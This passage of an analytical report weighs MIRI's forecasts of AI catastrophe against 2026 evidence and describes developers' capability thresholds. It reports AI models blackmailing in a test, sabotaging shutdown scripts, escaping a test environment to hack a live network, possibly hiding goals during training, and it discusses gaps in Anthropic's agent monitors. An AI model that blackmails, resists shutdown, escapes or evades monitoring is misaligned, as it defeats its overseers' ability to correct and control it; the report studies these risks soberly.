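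The same discount should apply in both directions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model may only be playing the part of a friendly assistant, but it may also only be playing a villain. They allow for this when they write that nine of ten models in one experiment "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) describes a possible example. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because its training included internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If a model is copying stories, its blackmail is weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would want. MIRI can reply that Anthropic did not intend this result, and that unintended drives are what it warns about. That is true, but the claim that such drives will survive correction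 and last into After needs other support.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that lessons from current models might become useless once AIs modify themselves, or once a breakthrough leads to a very different kind of AI. Those would include the lessons of misbehaviour. Barak goes further, saying that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, people should expect it later and worry less about the current approach. A participant in the discussion answered that either scaling up current methods or finding new ones might lead to superintelligence, and that the breakthrough could come at any time.

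Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the view that "it's easy to make AIs nice", and the six cases count against that view. But Barak doesn't think alignment is easy. He expects failures to grow along the way if developers do the job badly, so a cheating model would not surprise him much. Evidence about whether people can foresee failures, and whether their repairs last, would distinguish his view from MIRI's.

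Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same six cases, calling all of the behaviour distinctly human. They note that Hitler was a real person, so an antisemitic chatbot is better evidence for "human drives" than for alien ones. But the page also describes behaviour that is much harder to recognise as human. Two chatbots left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. adds GPT-4o's obsession with spirals. Neither side has yet said in advance which behaviour would count as human and which as alien. If they did, existing models could provide a fair test. Evidence of human drives might not reassure everyone, though, because, as S.K. points out, such drives did not prevent the Nazis.

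Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argues that people should be more consistent about treating good news as evidence. Many people became more worried because of Bing's Sydney persona. He thinks they should also take into account that developers have not since found it very hard to make reasonable assistants.

Sceptics can also be inconsistent. The commenter who defended arguments without experiments complained that people ask for a demonstration of some danger, then dismiss it as a toy when researchers produce one. Barnett and colleagues dismiss strange behaviour under *jailbreaks*, messages users write to get around a model's rules, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such hostile inputs. But S.K. notes that Grok's MechaHitler episode involved no jailbreak. It allegedly followed an instruction from the company's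 own staff not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

### What would change their minds

Barak asked in the discussion whether any evidence from current AIs would change what Yudkowsky or those who agree with him expect. One participant answered that models should fail almost none of their safety tests when the task is within their abilities. They should almost never refuse improperly, answer when they should have refused, trigger psychosis, delete whole codebases or lie in their written reasoning. The participant wrote that companies say they will keep these problems under control, so they should show that they can before they build anything stronger.

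The same participant offered "full human interpretability of GPT-2 Small" as an alternative. Researchers would have to explain everything the model does by what happens inside it. GPT-2 Small is the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters and is much too weak to threaten anyone.

Either result would be evidence from Before, so these answers partly rebut Barak's suspicion that no such evidence could matter. But the participant added that success probably wouldn't change their overall view, though it would substantially change their expectations and make the world seem much saner. Another participant warned against trying to drive failure rates to zero. Understanding GPT-2 Small does seem a better condition than a low failure rate, because a patiently scheming model could produce one by behaving well, while good behavior from GPT-2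 Small wouldn't make researchers understand it.

A sceptic complained that MIRI's side seemed to accept nothing short of near-perfect interpretability as evidence that an AI cares about people. Somebody who shares much of MIRI's worry replied that a good theoretical argument that some training method would produce an AI that cares about its user would be enough. They put their own estimate of doom below 99 per cent and said that people often persuade them of things they had thought less than 1 per cent likely. Someone who puts doom at 90 per cent would reach even odds after seeing evidence that is nine times as likely if doom is avoided as if it is not.

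In a 2023 forum exchange, Thane Ruthenis, who defends a view close to MIRI's, described a result that would be significant evidence against that view. An AI asked to write a piece of analytical software runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. It recognises the problem instead of inventing an answer, works out the new theory it needs, solves further problems that come up, and checks the result. The finished software works about as well as if a human programmer had done all this. The AI must also be similar to today's language models and keep their safety properties.

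This condition is useful because it combines high ability with continued good behaviour. Ruthenis's theory implies that an AI would not have both, so one that did would be a real surprise. The condition is also demanding, because isolated successes would not count. AIs would have to do such work routinely in most fields. The person asking compared it to testing intelligence by demanding a symphony, which very few people could produce, and wanted something that would allow an earlier change of mind. Ruthenis disliked having only such high bars to offer, but thought the subject made them necessary. Models have come much closer to the required ability since 2023, so whether the condition is met now depends more on whether they keep behaving well.

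Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves hinted at what evidence would count against their forecast. They write that a deeply helpful AI and one with stranger drives would act alike in ordinary cases, so "we need to look at the edge cases". Steady good behaviour in strange, high-pressure situations should therefore count in a model's favour. They also complain that no company has managed to prevent jailbreaks, and a model that nobody could jailbreak would remove that complaint. They don't say how far either result would lower their forecast.

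Soares has also called researchers' access to all the numbers inside a model a reason for hope, though he thinks the slow pace of interpretability research undermines that hope. Faster progress should therefore make him more hopeful. But he expects that a better understanding of AI will show people how to make it more capable before it shows them how to align it, so a breakthrough that encouraged Barak might alarm Soares unless work on capabilities stopped. Events could still show that Soares has the order wrong, so his position is not insulated from evidence.

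In the debate that gustaf transcribed, Yudkowsky claimed that current institutions can't align superintelligence. This may be the easiest claim to test now, because anyone can watch those institutions. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, and that the company did not give even a partial account until the end of July. If companies caught such incidents early, disclosed them promptly and fixed their causes, that would be evidence against his claim, wherever the danger line is.

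### When moving the line is ad hoc

MIRI may have good reasons to change its mind about whether a model is past the line. Suppose a forecaster writes in January that any AI able to survive for a month on hacked machines could take over. In June, a model does this in a test. Two years later, the model is in wide use, nothing terrible has happened, and the forecaster says the model was never past the line.

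If the forecaster moves the line only because everyone is still alive, the change is ad hoc. But if the machines in the test had no defenders, and the model lasted only two days in a later test with defenders, that would be a good reason to think it less capable, whether or not it had behaved well. One way to test such a change is to show the evidence about the model's abilities to somebody who doesn't know how it behaved in use. If that person would also move the line, the change is probably legitimate.

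The forecaster should also say what to expect if the new line is right, as the astronomers did when they calculated where to look for Neptune. For example, the forecaster might now say that an AI crosses the line if it survives a month against competent defenders, and stick to this when the next model does so. Each time the forecaster moves the line, even for a good reason, we should trust the next placement less. A forecaster who never writes down a line can neither pass nor fail this test.

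One of MIRI's older predictions shows how hard the test can be to apply. A page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment material, describes an AI that knows that it is an AI running on a computer, that it can model the programmers around it, and that the wider world matters to its goals. Past this threshold, the page says, we should expect an AI by default to look for ways to avoid being shut down. Today's models can state all of these facts about themselves.

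In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down mid-task. This looked like what Arbital had predicted. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, then reported that the models mostly seemed to be trying to finish the task. They stopped resisting when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task. A defender of the experiment replied that some models had resisted even after very explicit instructions, which Nanda's explanation did not fully cover.

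If the resistance does turn out to be mostly confusion, someone who shares MIRI's view could say that a model that really understands its situation also knows it is too weak to escape, and so has no reason to try. MIRI was saying long before these models existed that a misaligned AI would wait until it could win, so this reply isn't ad hoc. It also makes a new prediction, that models will resist more often as they come to believe that resistance would work. If researchers convinced models that it would work and the models still let people switch them off, it would be ad hoc to reply that they hadn't *really* understood their situation, unless somebody could say what further understanding they lacked and how to test for it.

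## How the models of 2026 compare with MIRI's conditions

By December 2026, researchers had tested leading AI models on breaking into computer networks, persuading people and carrying out AI research. All three abilities appear in the five conditions in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, so the results give some idea of how close the models are to the danger line. The table compares the models with those conditions and with the two tests in the 2025 book. It covers only published evidence, and developers may have stronger unreleased models.

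| Condition or test | Models of December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Can build a nanosystem, and has permission | Unknown | Tests of hacking, persuasion and AI research don't measure this |
| (b) Can build one without permission, by getting online and paying a helper | Unknown | Models can get online, but the engineering ability is as uncertain as in (a) |
| (c) Can get online without permission and build something smarter on hacked machines | Fall short | They manage the break-in but still need people to build a better model |
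| (d) Can manipulate people as if they were machinery | Fall short | They out-argue experts, but the effects are modest and mostly fade |
| (e) Can improve itself until it meets (b) or (d) | Fall short | AI does much of the research on its successors, under human direction |
| Book: can kill everyone | Probably fall short | Nobody can test this directly, but the evidence on (c), (d) and (e) points that way |
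| Book: can resist having its goals changed | Unknown | Developers can still retrain and delete models, but might not notice a hidden goal |

### Breaking into networks

Conditions (b) and (c) both require an AI to get onto the internet without permission, and at least one model has done so. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, a model found new security flaws by itself, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence consultancy Booz Allen. This meets the first half of condition (c). OpenAI says its Astra model, then unreleased, played no part in the incident. Astra has since proved much better at hacking than the model it replaced.

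The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI then built harder networks, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

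*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, and nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without login details for the company's systems. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

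The number of successful runs comes from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for a lot longer. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

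GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is good evidence that it can break into this network reliably. If its true success rate were only 78 per cent, it would succeed twelve times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. But all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

AISI's network was also easier to attack than a well-defended company in several ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. One family of Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models'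 results.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what the public can do with the models. This matters less for MIRI's question, because these safeguards are mainly meant to stop people misusing a model, and MIRI is asking what a model could do if it had its own reasons to attack. The absence of defenders matters more, because an AI that tried to take over would have opponents who fought back.

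A second test, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the AI security company Irregular, gives a more mixed picture. The model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but it made no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. It averaged 100 per cent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 per cent for evasion, up from 51. The evasion score may matter more to condition (c), because an AI that had to build a successor on hacked machines would need to avoid detection the whole time.

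### Building a smarter successor

The second half of condition (c) and all of condition (e) depend on how good AI is at AI research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of this ability, which is choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Its eight research problems covered subjects such as selecting training data and training language models. The participants were 20 AI models and 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They all described their experiments to the same AI assistant, which coded and ran them, so a model couldn't do better just by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

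The researchers then compared how much chip time each model needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it could reach in about 17 hours what took an expert 40. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

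Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions for originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions contained no such component either, so the result may only mean that nobody needed to invent anything to do well in 40 hours, rather than that AI can't yet make the discoveries it would need to improve itself without help.

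The bigger limitation is that the problems came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because the sample was so small, and the experts still had the scores. One chip is also far less than developers use to train a leading model. An AI hiding on hacked machines would need to find a great deal of computing power or a way to manage without it.

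Doubling the efficiency of experiments doesn't double the speed of research, either. If experiments take up half of a project's time, making them 2.3 times as efficient shortens the project by about 28 per cent. Progress could still be fast if the recent trend continued. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend on their small problems also holds for full-scale research.

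Evidence from inside the companies is less controlled but covers real work. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It published the estimate with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives details. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, which is the main reason to think current models fall short of conditions (c) and (e).

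Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, which it sorted into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken over. Because Claude models were assessing Claude's contribution, a systematic error in their judgement could affect the whole result. The estimate also measures the share of tasks rather than the share of progress, so if people still make the few decisions that matter most, 26 per cent overstates how close Claude is to doing the research alone.

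Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, in connection with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covered AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which is much easier to meet than condition (e). Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless the situation changed quickly or they refer to different things.

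MIRI's list also has a gap. The AI in condition (c) builds its successor on hacked machines, but developers are already giving models the chips, code and authority to work on their successors. A misaligned model that led most of this research could influence the next model without hacking anything. Yudkowsky's "etcetera" could cover this case, but a developer who checks only whether a model can escape would miss it.

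### Changing people's minds

Condition (d) depends on how well an AI can manipulate people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

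The AI moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI still won by 4.1 points. It lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The AI made about 12 checkable claims in a conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 normally. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. In a third experiment, without the limits, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

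The AI could also influence what people did. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

These are large effects for a short conversation, but most of them didn't last. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who could treat people as machinery could choose what a person does and rely on them doing it.

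People in these experiments had also agreed to a conversation in which the other side argued with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot secretly argued against its user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly.

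Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the results of persuasion studies haven't carried over to the real world. If campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman means of persuasion, he says, we should expect to see its effects, and he finds no evidence of them. He thinks this matters for other abilities too, because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score skills for which we can compare test results with real-world results. If he is right, there is also reason to be cautious about TasteVal's results, because its problems are clean and quickly scored.

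Average changes in opinion are an imperfect measure of condition (d), though, because an AI that needs one accomplice can approach many people and ignore everyone who refuses. If one person in a thousand would agree, and each decides independently, an AI that approached 5,000 people would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding an accomplice. For condition (b), it could pay people, as Yudkowsky suggests, without changing anyone's mind.

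Yudkowsky seems to have had something stronger than debating skill in mind for condition (d). Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* he imagines deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to give people scientifically literate arguments about everything, and dismisses the idea as far too weak to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He also writes of an AI with a clear option to "brain-level-persuade the operators". The operators are a small group who may work with the AI every day and can give it more access. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it, but they tested strangers, who had little to lose by agreeing. Their results put current models below condition (d) for persuading the public, but are weaker evidence about persuading an AI's own overseers.

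### Molecular machinery

Conditions (a) and (b) require an AI that can build a nanosystem. The tests of hacking, persuasion and AI research don't measure this ability, so a model could do well on all of them without having it. The steps in Yudkowsky's story that come after predicting protein shapes are hard to assess, because nobody has a working nanosystem to compare a model's designs with.

In a fair test, researchers would ask a model to design parts of such a system that laboratories could safely make and measure, starting with simple ones. They would also record how many attempts failed before each success. If the biologists Clara Collier spoke to are right that slow experiments are needed, an AI in condition (b) would have to pay its helper repeatedly over months or years, giving people many more chances to notice.

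An "unknown" is not evidence that current models fall short of a condition or that they are close to meeting it. A reader's view of conditions (a) and (b) will depend mostly on how plausible they found nanosystems before looking at any model.

### The book's two tests

Nobody can test directly whether a model could kill everyone, but current models probably can't do so by their own efforts. As S.K. pointed out, no existing model could survive without people. An AI would have to keep factories and power stations running by itself, which takes far more than the ability to break into a network. Current models also still need people to direct the research that would make them more capable. The conclusion is less certain for many copies with wide access to laboratories and infrastructure, because their power would depend on what people had connected them to.

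It is harder to judge whether models can resist having their goals changed. Developers can still retrain, withdraw and delete their models, so no known model can resist correction to the point that people can't stop it. A model could also resist in a weaker way, by hiding a goal during training in order to keep it, and whether current models do this is unknown. Good behaviour in tests can't settle the question, because leading models often recognise when someone is testing them.

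Some of the best figures on everyday control, including the 26 per cent estimate, come from Anthropic. IT之家 reports that the company uses two systems to supervise its AI agents. One automatically checks their actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. The other reviews what agents have already done, marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to a person.

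The blocked actions are evidence that Anthropic can still stop its agents when it sees a problem. They are poor evidence of how often the agents resist control, because the total doesn't separate deliberate resistance from ordinary mistakes and leaves out anything both systems missed. People read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system marks, so Anthropic relies on AI to decide what they see. This works as long as the supervising AI is trustworthy and can recognise what the other agents are doing.

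An outsider could learn more if Anthropic also had people read a random sample of the unmarked transcripts. If they read 3,000 and found no serious misbehaviour, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a thousand unmarked transcripts. With a billion decisions a month, that would still allow a great many failures, and a model that hid its reasoning well could also fool the readers.

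### No catastrophe so far

If models partly meet several conditions and everyone is still alive, that is only weak evidence that MIRI was wrong about what is dangerous, because most of the conditions require several abilities at once. An AI that can hack its way out but can't build a successor has half of what condition (c) describes, but that doesn't make it half as deadly. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a model got out, people found it, and everyone could study what had happened. MIRI and its critics would both expect to survive a failure like this, so surviving it does little to show which side is right.

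The partial results support MIRI's premise that AI development on its present course is moving towards the danger line. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's weakly defended network for the first time, and by November another could take over a hardened one for $168. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Neither trend shows when AI will cross the line, since the remaining steps might be much harder. The trends also don't support the claim that alignment will fail once AI has crossed it.

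The breakout also fits Boaz Barak's expectation that AI will fail visibly before it can take over. That is less reassuring if gaining one ability leads to the others, as condition (e) suggests. A model that became much better at AI research might soon design a successor that could manipulate people or do new kinds of engineering. Models could then meet all the remaining conditions within a short time.

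MIRI's leaders don't appear to think we have crossed the line. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien called their 2026 account of the escapes at OpenAI *One Year Closer*, which implies the worst is still to come. In his August debate with Geoffrey Irving, Yudkowsky treated aligning superintelligence as a problem institutions have yet to face.

The situation would be different if a model fully met one of the conditions. Suppose researchers showed in a sealed laboratory that a model could break out of a copy of its own network and train a smarter successor without help, and developers then used it widely for five years. According to *AGI Ruin*, a misaligned AI at that level kills everyone. If everyone were still alive after five years, there could be several explanations. The model might have been aligned, which would be strong evidence against MIRI's forecast of 90 per cent or more. Condition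 (c) might have been a bad example of a dangerous level, perhaps because defenders could always shut the successor down. The model might also be misaligned and still waiting to act.

Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by examining the model's internal workings for a hidden goal, or by letting a team of defenders try to stop the successor in another sealed test. The evidence would be more useful if MIRI said now which result it expects. MIRI could also say whether a model that met condition (c) in the laboratory would be past the danger line, since current models have come closest to meeting that condition.

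## How developers set capability thresholds

The companies that build the most powerful models have to decide every few months whether to train or release another one, so they can't wait for someone to locate the point where AI failures become too dangerous to learn from. Many have set their own *framework thresholds*, which are capability levels in a developer's safety policy that call for stated safeguards or decisions once a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, compared twelve safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include such thresholds.

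### From a feared harm to a rule

Developers start with a *threat model*, a specific account of how an AI could contribute to a disaster. In one of Anthropic's, someone with an undergraduate science degree uses a model to make and release a biological weapon. The developer then works out what the model would have to be able to do, in this case give such a person significant help. To test for this, it might give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far they get. Finally, it decides what to do if the test shows that the model can give that help. Anthropic uses separate AI classifiers to block dangerous conversations, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and protects the model's files against theft.

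OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets five conditions for tracking an ability. There must be a plausible path from the ability to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also go beyond what people could already do without advanced AI, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be possible to build tests that closely follow the risk.

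The testing condition means that a danger nobody can measure yet gets no threshold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI puts autonomous replication, *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on tests) and bypassing safety mechanisms in a separate group of research categories because it doesn't yet understand them well enough or lacks good tests for them. A misaligned AI would need abilities like these to escape control.

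Anthropic has also found testing difficult. Its first policy, from 2023, included a safety margin. Tests were supposed to give a warning before a model came within a factor of six of the threshold in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict confidently how large the margin should be. It also stopped choosing its tests in advance, since fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger a warning too early. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This let them use better evidence as it appeared, but an argument is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

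### Anthropic's thresholds for AI itself

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has four thresholds but no separate one for hacking. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI, and one concerns automated research.

The misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic thinks the threshold is most likely to apply soon to models working inside AI companies, where they could interfere with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety.

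Anthropic responds to this threshold mainly by publishing a risk report every three to six months on its models' abilities and tendencies and how it monitors them. It expects to continue to have a strong argument that its models won't commit such sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee this, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic also has to decide what counts as "plausible", "highly relied on" and "moderate", none of which is defined by a number.

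Anthropic considers the threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". For the latter, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

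Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Progress has doubled if developers achieve two years' worth of that growth, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), in one year.

This is harder than doubling the productivity of researchers, who also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

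software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With the same computers, a company that doubles its labour, whether human or AI, makes progress only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour.

Anthropic revised the definition in July to settle another ambiguity. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, but AI tools kept it at the old rate. AI would then have doubled the rate relative to progress without it. Anthropic doesn't count this, because the rate of progress might stay flat. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision was the second since February, when Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that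 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings, and to become better at finding *jailbreaks* than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will report on all this, subject to outside review. None of these plans requires it to stop training more capable models.

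Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve a risk report if an important part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models pose similar risks.

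### Giving up the promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026.

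The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, the standard it recommends for the industry is much stricter than its own plan. Under that standard, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a top-tier state nor its own most privileged employees could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Once research is automated, AI may be doing much of the safety analysis, so the developer should also consider whether AI has tampered with the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard unilaterally.

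Its reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Unilateral pauses do have this problem, but every leading developer could use the same argument, and a commitment that depends on what rivals do protects people least when the race is closest.

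Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several companies are equally advanced and one is careless, though Anthropic remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

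### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines a High and a Critical level for each. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The Critical level for self-improvement is close to full automation, and all three companies define a comparable level.

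| Developer and date of wording | Threshold based on speed | Threshold based on replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
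| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress substantially faster than historical rates, through the use of AI | A model could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at similar cost |

A company whose progress doubled because of AI could therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's. It might also be past Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means.

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed in 2025 to halting further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a board committee can overrule them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous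 system without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The three tracked categories don't include loss of control as such. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for it, as well as for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

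Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (latest version 3.1, April 2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when it could pose a risk of severe harm if the company added no further safeguards. Under the 2025 wording, a model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, the company added a second type of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas.

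Google DeepMind (2025) extended its policy to misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It had already been experimenting with capability levels based on whether a model was stealthy enough and understood its situation well enough to undermine human control. It then tied misalignment more closely to AI research, because models that do such research are likely to be used in building and running the company's other models. Version 3.1 of the policy merged the two areas.

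Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a *safety case*, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For the most advanced research abilities, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. Its own governance bodies judge whether the case is good enough. An analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers it an improvement overall but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

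Google DeepMind made two statements about AI speeding up its work, in October and November 2026, that are hard to reconcile. Both might be true if its progress had sped up by 20 per cent. Because "substantially" isn't defined by a number, nobody outside the company can tell whether that would be enough to reach the threshold.

### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

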